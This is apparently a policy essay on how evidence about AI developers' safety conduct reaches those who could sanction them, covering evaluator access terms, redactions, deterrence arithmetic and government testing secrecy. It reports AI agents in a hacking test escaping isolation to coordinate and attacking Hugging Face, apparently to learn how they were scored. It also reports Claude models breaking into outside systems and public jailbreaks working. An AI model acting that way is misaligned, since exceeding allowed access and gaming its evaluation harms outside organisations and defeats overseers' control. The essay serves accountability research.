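# Private evidence about AI developers' safety conduct: what testers and employees know, and whether it can lead to sanctions

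## Who sees a developer's safety conduct, and who could punish a breach

A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, trains AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Most such companies publish a safety framework, which says how the company will test its models for severe dangers and how it will respond if it finds them. Anyone can read the framework, but far fewer people can see whether the company follows it, because the test results, incident logs and internal decisions stay inside the company, and the people who see them have often agreed not to disclose them. Customers, investors and regulators could punish a developer for breaking its commitments, but they mostly rely on what the developer chooses to publish. Whether they punish a breach therefore depends on how evidence reaches them from the people who have it.

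### What developers promise

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve frameworks existed by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models.

In most of these documents, the developer names a capability threshold, such as a model's being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and promises to have stronger safeguards in place once a model reaches it. All twelve companies described safeguards for releasing a model, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at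 the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Outsiders could read the announcement but could not check whether OpenAI had recognised the danger promptly, or whether the safeguards were running while engineers were still building the model.

Developers can easily change these promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls itself a "voluntary framework" and describes the goals in the company's safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough. Anthropic also revises the policy often, and issued five versions between February and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the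 employee who led the drafting of the new policy, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, even if readers had the impression that it could not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because openly revising a promise does not breach it, a company that can revise its promises before they fall due will seldom need to break them.

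California's Senate Bill 53 partly turns developers' safety promises into legal duties by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. But the wording of the frameworks makes compliance hard to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. There are few outside checks on compliance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which also cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

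Keeping a safety promise takes money and time. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, and a company that delays a release can lose customers to a rival. Anthropic cites this competitive pressure to explain why it no longer promises certain safeguards regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A company may keep an expensive promise out of conviction, or because its staff insist on it. A company without that conviction will keep the promise only if other people make breaking it worse for the company than keeping it.

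### The people who know

Three kinds of informed party hold evidence that the public lacks.

Employees see the most of a developer's safety conduct. Depending on their job, they may read incident logs, work with unreleased models and attend the meetings where managers decide whether a safeguard is ready. Anthropic has committed to giving its full, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of its staff.

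Contracted evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or review a developer's evidence under an agreement with the developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the unedited text a model produces while working through a problem), and non-public information about how they monitor AI inside the company. Access has widened since. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

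Government testers are public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre known as CAISI (later CAISSI). They can examine models before public release and compare their behaviour against classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks.

These people hold a private signal, which is evidence about a developer's conduct that only one party or a closed group observes. A public signal is evidence that everyone observes and that everyone knows the others observe. If a memo leaks separately to five investors and each believes nobody else has it, the signal is still private even though all five know the same fact, so none of them can count on the others to react.

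Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows the difference, because it exists in two versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be above two. The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubled rate of AI progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of it, as one way of crossing a major threshold. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The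 review made METR's judgement public, but much of the evidence behind it remained private.

### The people who could punish

A sanctioner is any party that can penalize a developer. The main candidates differ in what penalties they can impose and how much of the developer's safety conduct they normally see.

| Sanctioner | What it can do | What it ordinarily sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | Take their business to a rival, or refuse to install a model | The product, published reports, the news |
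| Investors | Sell shares, withhold new money, press for a change of management | Financial filings, published reports, the news |
| Regulators and prosecutors | Demand documents, investigate, and fine or sue where the law allows | Whatever the developer must report, and whatever a subpoena turns up |
| Insurers | Raise premiums, exclude a risk, refuse cover | The developer's answers to their questions, and past claims |
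| Employees | Refuse a task, resign, join a rival | Inside evidence from their own part of the company |

Rival developers are a marginal entry on this list. Anthropic has made some of its commitments conditional on what competitors do, so if a company neglects safety, its rivals may respond by showing less restraint themselves.

Public authorities have recently been the most active. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reported that California's attorney general had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an investigation into safety practices at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both steps came after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked outside organisations. Evidence about investors is thinner. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026)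 reported that Anthropic's shares jumped in November 2026 on news of the pause. This suggests that shareholders do not always punish caution, but it is weak evidence that they would punish a breach, and they were reacting to a public announcement rather than to private evidence.

Comparing the table with the informed parties shows that those who know about a developer's safety conduct are mostly not those who could punish a breach. METR has seen inside four of the largest developers, but it cannot fine them or take away their customers. It can publish, within the terms of its contracts. A government tester works for the same state as the regulator, but it typically cannot penalise anyone, and secrecy rules may limit what it passes on. An insurer could make a reckless developer's business much more expensive, but it has to price the risk largely from what the developer discloses. Employees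 are the exception because they both know and can act, but one resignation rarely hurts a large company. Many resignations at once would, so a mass departure is a coordinated sanction, meaning a punishment that works only if several sanctioners act together.

### When the threat of punishment deters

Game theorists study situations like this as repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice repeatedly and can base their decisions on what happened before. In each period, the developer keeps or breaks its promise, and the sanctioners continue to trust it or punish it. Sanctioners can deter a breach by threatening to punish it in later periods. If there were only one period, a developer that gained from a breach would have nothing to fear afterwards. When each party has to judge the others' conduct from signals that only it sees, game theorists call this private monitoring.

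The strength of that hold depends on the discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. At δ = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. A patient company that expects to be in business for decades has a δ close to 1, while one that expects the next year to settle the whole market has a lower δ because it cares less about what comes after.

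Punishment can also strike the innocent. A false alarm is a bad signal that arises although the developer kept its promise: a test gives a spurious result, or an employee misreads a log. Let

- *g* be what the developer gains now from a breach,
- *b* the probability of punishment after a breach,
- *k* the probability of punishment when the developer has kept its promise, and
- *L* the loss that punishment brings, counted from the next period on.

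A developer that keeps its promise expects to lose δ*kL* to false alarms. One that breaks it gains *g* and expects to lose δ*bL*. Keeping the promise is the better choice when

*g* < δ(*b* − *k*)*L*.

To deter a breach, the developer's gain from it must be smaller than the increase in the probability of punishment times the loss from punishment, discounted by δ because the loss comes later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer gains 10 from a breach and loses 100 if punished, and that δ is 0.9. If sanctioners punish 30% of breaches and 5% of honest periods, the right-hand side is 0.9 × (0.30 − 0.05) × 100 = 22.5, and the threat deters. If they punish 20% of honest periods instead, it falls to 9 and the threat fails, even though they still punish 30% of breaches, because behaving well now does less to protect the developer from punishment.

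The developer's patience, δ, affects the threat both by discounting *L* and, if punishment is ongoing, by changing *L* itself. If the developer loses *c* in every later period, then *L* = *c*/(1 − δ). With *c* = 10, the loss is 100 at δ = 0.9, as above, but only 20 at δ = 0.5. With the original 30% and 5%, the threat therefore shrinks from 22.5 to 2.5.

### Three ways for evidence to fail

Secrecy does harm through its effect on *b*. Before a breach leads to punishment, somebody has to see it, pass on the evidence and persuade someone who can impose sanctions that it happened. These steps fail for different reasons, but people who complain that nobody holds AI companies to account often treat them as one.

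People who could punish a breach sometimes do not know about it. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and Nolan writes that the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers made the incident public. Even with extensive access, the evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) remained significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant, as did Anthropic's own researchers. Developers' own reports are of limited help. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI welcomed the company's new risk reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

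In other cases, people know about a developer's conduct but are not allowed to disclose it. METR could publish its main conclusions from the October assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. That is a real concern, but outsiders cannot check whether it justifies each redaction. Even within METR, only the researchers directly involved are given facts about unreleased models, and they discuss the models only by codename (METR, 2026). Employees who speak can lose their jobs. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety group.

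People who speak up may not be believed. METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February risk report. In the original, METR openly stated that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. But a customer reading the review had to weigh one group of specialists against another without seeing the non-public material METR had used. An anonymous employee with no reputation to stake would find it even harder to be believed, because a sanctioner cannot easily tell a true report from a mistake or a grudge.

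Fixing one of these failures may not fix another, and can make it worse. Developers tend to grant deeper access in return for confidentiality, so an evaluator who learns more may have to keep more of it secret. Suppose an informed party sees 90% of breaches, evidence gets out in 20% of those cases, and sanctioners believe it and act 80% of the time. Then *b* is the product of these three chances, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 14%. With the earlier figures (a gain of 10, a loss of 100, δ of 0.9 and false alarms at 5%), deterrence needs a *b* of just over 16%. Perfect observation would raise *b* only to 16%, which is still too low. Doubling the share of cases in which evidence gets out would raise it to nearly 29%, which is enough provided that looser confidentiality rules did not also let out many more false alarms.

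## What contracted evaluators may see and what they may publish

Before a contracted evaluator starts work, it agrees with the developer on what it may see and, usually, what it may publish. The developer can then withhold evidence by not showing it to the evaluator or by removing it from the report. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a useful example because the investigators published an unusually full account of their terms.

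### The Hugging Face investigation, step by step

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began in a test of how well the company's models could exploit software flaws. The agents taking the test were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently in search of clues about how the scoring program worked. OpenAI then brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings and describes how they worked.

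The parties reached their agreement on July 29. OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13. Fortune (2026) reported a window of only July 7 to July 13, and nearly all the records the investigators read did come from that week. The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed. The agreement excluded the matters that bear most directly on OpenAI's safety conduct, including how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how effective the company's own investigation and planned repairs were. Even before any redactions, the investigators could therefore learn a great deal about OpenAI's agents but rather little about whether the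 company had kept its promises.

Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher did the work. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. For the first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

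OpenAI still controlled what the investigators saw. They could request data but could not pull it from OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated that model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators had so much text to get through in so little time that they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that these agents had probably made errors nobody caught.

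The investigators wrote private reports for OpenAI as they worked. A private report does not reach anyone outside the company who could impose sanctions, but it can lead the company to provide better evidence. METR's second report listed gaps in the data, and OpenAI responded by arranging the third visit and supplying the larger set of transcripts.

OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. The investigators had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work at a high level, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report had quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI let the investigators publish thirty, and they paraphrased some of the others. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the research model, and part of the name that one agent had given itself.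 OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell how much the changes in emphasis softened the original report.

The published report opens with a redaction statement, in which METR says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on cutting an important fact, the two sides could have agreed on wording to mark the gap; otherwise, METR would have had to qualify the statement. This makes it hard for a developer to hide that important evidence is missing, even though it can hide what the evidence shows. But the statement depends on METR's judgement of what is important, and an insurer or a prosecutor may care about facts that did not affect METR's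 conclusions. It also does not cover anything that OpenAI never showed the investigators.

METR published its assessment on August 26. OpenAI released its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* the same day and wrote in it that METR's assessment had informed its own analysis. METR's investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so their work does not confirm OpenAI's account.

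Nolan reported that critics faulted OpenAI for giving METR too little time and access. One of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed says he was the technical contact for the investigation. METR had published its own proposal for a thorough investigation in its *Updates* on July 28, the day before the agreement. It covered the questions outsiders should answer, the access they might need and how to share the findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted independent researchers to lead or closely review inquiries into the worst incidents. They would run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggested that narrower ones might come first to give the public basic facts sooner.

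The Hugging Face investigation was of this narrower kind. It left out three topics on METR's list: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The return visits partly address the complaint about time, but not the one about scope.

### Reports that needed OpenAI's approval

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its earlier work on the company's models. In October 2025, METR described its review of tests that OpenAI had run before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. In those tests, OpenAI trained the model for harmful uses to see whether a malicious user could push it over a danger threshold. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI also kept the review narrow. METR could recommend only changes that the company could make within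 14 business days using data it could obtain, and it did not assess whether releasing the model was wise. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine.

OpenAI's review led to one material edit. METR had asked the company for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework. METR's description of the response mentioned differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because it treats drafts as confidential. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions, but it concerned the only urgent recommendation that METR counted as no more than partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical dangers, but did not share them. The deleted comparison would have helped readers judge whether those thresholds were firm enough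 to test. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 had gone through a similar review, which also left its conclusions unchanged.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve METR's post. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chains of thought, and told it about some internal incidents. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR says it made no changes it considered problematic. Under the contract, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

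METR told readers this and warned them not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. The warning was apt, because METR relied partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied when it judged that the model's abilities were not far beyond the state of the art. An informal understanding works as long as both sides want to keep working together. It offers less protection in the case that matters most, when an evaluator finds something the developer badly wants to keep quiet.

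### Private evidence and public conclusions

METR negotiated more freedom for the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could use. METR then wrote the public report without needing anyone's approval. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

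Each company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. All four stayed, but if one had left, readers would not have known whether it had disliked METR's findings or had never joined. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR noted this only where it considered the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were omitted without any note in the text.

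Under a different procedure, Anthropic writes its own risk reports, and METR reads a fuller version than the public gets and publishes a critique. METR lists five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. In the earliest, METR commented on whether Anthropic's planned redactions were appropriate, though it had to take many of the company's statements on trust.

This procedure allows an outsider to tell readers when the public text is misleading. Brinsa recounts that METR used figures in the private version of the August 2026 report to calculate that one indicator implied a research speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. Anthropic had some reason for its wording, since it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public could still read METR's objection,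 including the 1.97 figure.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leaders of several frontier developers called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, explained why this matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test reveals little about dangers that arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, or about how the company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour. The evaluator therefore learns mostly about the product, although most of the promises in a safety framework concern what the company does.

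More than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation groups soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers to narrow their NDAs, to let evaluators speak directly to company boards, and to redact only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They also asked for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unfavourable finding. Some signatories run organisations that would gain from such access, but the case for a time limit is good, because details of a training run may lose their commercial value within two years and still show whether the company kept its word.

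Anthropic admitted six METR employees as evaluators in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require the redaction of certain sensitive findings. A company can redact findings without vetoing conclusions, as METR's heavily redacted October assessment showed. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

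Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic offered METR broader terms for investigating these incidents than OpenAI had offered after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week investigation, which the two sides can extend, and to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its employees may give METR confidential information. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, and that set contained a fourth incident.

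OpenAI's November agreements differ by assessor. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal.

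The rule about conversations is sensible in that employees can misremember or misunderstand, and checking what they say against other evidence reduces false alarms. But an outsider may first hear in conversation that managers overruled a safety team, and there may be no document to confirm it. The public would then learn only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

The findings from the other agreements are for different readers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report primarily to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but customers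 and regulators can do little with a report written for the developer's staff.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a format that would suit them better. Evaluators would take a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or refute each, and publish the result. Apollo is due to test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developer. A regulator can do more with a finding that a particular claim is false than with a general judgement that risk is low.

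The agreements have shifted over time from approval of a whole report towards control over the evidence in it.

| Work | What the developer could do | What limited it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss review, October 2025 | Withhold approval of the post | METR told readers about the approval requirement |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Leave silently, or redact facts about itself | No right to approve the public report; redaction statement |
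| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Block conclusions that rested on non-public information | METR could freely publish what rested on public information |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Set the scope, and redact non-public information | METR could describe the scope and terms; redaction statement |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Require redaction of certain sensitive findings | No veto over conclusions |
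| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Ask for redaction, or refuse to attest to what employees said | No redaction merely for unfavourable findings; Apollo can report a refusal |

### Why developers ask for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as computing power and training details, is commercially sensitive. The Hugging Face records raise both concerns. They show agents exploiting software flaws and using stolen credentials, and they mention outside services whose connection to the incident was not yet public. Raw chains of thought might also give a rival clues about how OpenAI trains its models.

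Evaluators can lose secrets as well. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a spy seeking a developer's secrets might find a small nonprofit an easier target than the developer itself, and the risk grows with every organisation to which the developer gives access.

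In its note on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR argued that developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders who will not pass them on, and that developers may reasonably check a report for accidental disclosures. Without such assurances, OpenAI would probably not have handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has also published more about the confidentiality and publication terms for its outside testers, so readers can learn some of the rules that apply to a report.

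These are reasons to withhold particular facts, but weaker reasons to let the developer decide which facts qualify, because a developer can apply the same label to a valuable training method and to an embarrassing change between two drafts. Someone with no stake in the outcome could compare the redacted and unredacted versions of a report and judge whether a redaction protected a secret or only the developer's reputation. At present the evaluator makes that judgment, often while hoping that the same company will hire it again.

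### The need for another invitation

METR does not depend on developers for income. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its assessments, and by August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It does accept access and free use of models, including about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation. It can also test released models without any agreement, as it did with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The developer then cannot edit the report, but METR sees no more of the company than any other user does, because only the developer can grant inside access.

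METR wrote in the Hugging Face report that it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Most of these choices are defensible individually, but customers choosing between developers need such comparisons.

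The pressure to withhold findings can grow as access improves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an evaluator values its future access to a developer at 100, and that publishing a harsh finding raises the chance of losing that access by 5 percentage points. With δ at 0.9, publishing the finding has to be worth more than 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to the evaluator. If the developer then grants much deeper access, worth 300, the threshold rises to 13.5, and the evaluator has reason to leave out findings it would previously have published.

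Concern for its reputation gives an evaluator a reason not to be too lenient. Developers gain from an outside assessment only if readers believe it, so an evaluator that softens its findings too much becomes less useful to the companies that invite it. Neither METR nor its readers can know exactly how much softening is too much. But since the need for access mostly encourages leniency, a criticism that METR does publish deserves more weight than the same criticism from a group with no access to lose.

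## What government testers learn and why little of it is published

Government testers have state funding and can draw on classified knowledge that a nonprofit such as METR lacks. But in the United States and Britain, they see most unreleased models only because developers agree to show them. Their superiors may also have their own reasons to keep a finding quiet, so testers may have to satisfy both the developer and their own government before they can publish.

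### How government testing works

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US government early access to their models.

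The American institute and its British counterpart published the results of two joint tests in late 2024, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. Their staff had limited time with each model before its release, and compared it with earlier models on tasks in biology, hacking and software development. They also tested Claude with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks worked in most cases.

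The joint tests did not cover incident logs or management decisions, so they did not show whether the company had kept its promises. But a test of a model's abilities can show that a developer must now act on a promise, because a government tester may find that the model has crossed a threshold in the developer's framework before the developer admits it.

The developer usually hears the results first and can act on them. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Private testing made the product safer without any threat of punishment. Sanctions matter when the developer does not want to fix the problem, because private testing works less well then.

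Testers who want to tell the public what they learn face legal barriers. Developers share technical details in confidence. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals a company's secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Officials can also classify information whose release could damage national security.

Outsiders can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but agencies may withhold classified material, confidential business information and some records of internal deliberation. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. So a promise of secrecy that helps a tester get evidence from a developer also helps the government refuse later requests for it. British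 law has similar exemptions, though officials must weigh some of them against the public interest.

### Washington stops publishing

CAISI did publish critical findings in 2025, when it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones and were easier to hijack. It needed no confidentiality agreement because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The report also suited an administration that wanted to promote American AI, so it does not show that CAISI could have published equally harsh findings about an American company.

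By June 2026, the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays this from a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency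 (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides after consulting other officials.

The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get it before the public does. The developer and the government choose these partners together. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

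The order deals much more with protecting information than with releasing it. Access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish any. The order does not mention CAISI, though the lead agencies must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs.

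The benchmarks also cover only part of what developers promise in their safety frameworks. They measure hacking ability, and the order sets up no comparable process for biological weapons or for models that evade human control. Because the threshold is classified, an outsider who learned that a model was "covered" could not tell whether it had also crossed the threshold in its developer's own framework.

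### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework the order called for (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks to the news site Axios. The legal nonprofit Protect Democracy summarised the leaks in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The framework reportedly applies to closed models with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the 30-day review, during which the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access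 and restrict its own employees' use of it.

Restricting employees' access may make the model harder to steal, but it also lets fewer people inside the company see how the model behaves while officials decide what to do about it. The framework leaves out open models, which any research group can download and test after release, so the secrecy applies to the models that outsiders are least able to check.

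On August 7, Protect Democracy filed FOIA requests with two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme, but not for test results. The group argued that the order provides for classifying only the benchmarking method. It also cited an unnamed White House official who had told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

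Protect Democracy sued on September 1. Two weeks later, the White House science office made the first release, 132 pages that were almost entirely redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). They showed little beyond the involvement of two senior technology officials. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In March, the same office had proposed its first FOIA rules, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), and affirmed a commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure of records".

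A court can overrule an agency's refusal, and the agency has to prove that an exemption applies. But an agency can often do this with sworn statements, if they are reasonably specific and nothing in the record contradicts them or shows bad faith (D.C. Circuit, 2025). People who have never seen the documents will find it hard to contradict an official's description of them.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, Semafor reported. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped to lead, supported the aim of advancing AI safely but objected to a confidential review process. Publishing the framework would show what developers have agreed to do without revealing how well any model can hack. Unless it is published, a customer cannot tell whether a company that releases a model early has broken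 an agreement or never made one.

### A tester that reports to the White House

By November, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This followed an order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

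The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. The centre had no permanent leader. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

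Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could be right, since a tester with the president's attention may be better able to get a dangerous model fixed but less able to tell the public it was dangerous. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had changed a finding, but the centre publishes nothing, so outsiders could not tell if someone had.

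### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute also relies on voluntary access and has no power to punish, but it publishes more. In May 2024, it reported results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers learned about the state of the technology but had no grounds to punish any particular company. The reports on the joint tests later that year named the developers. The institute published a report on trends across more than 30 models in December 2025 and an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

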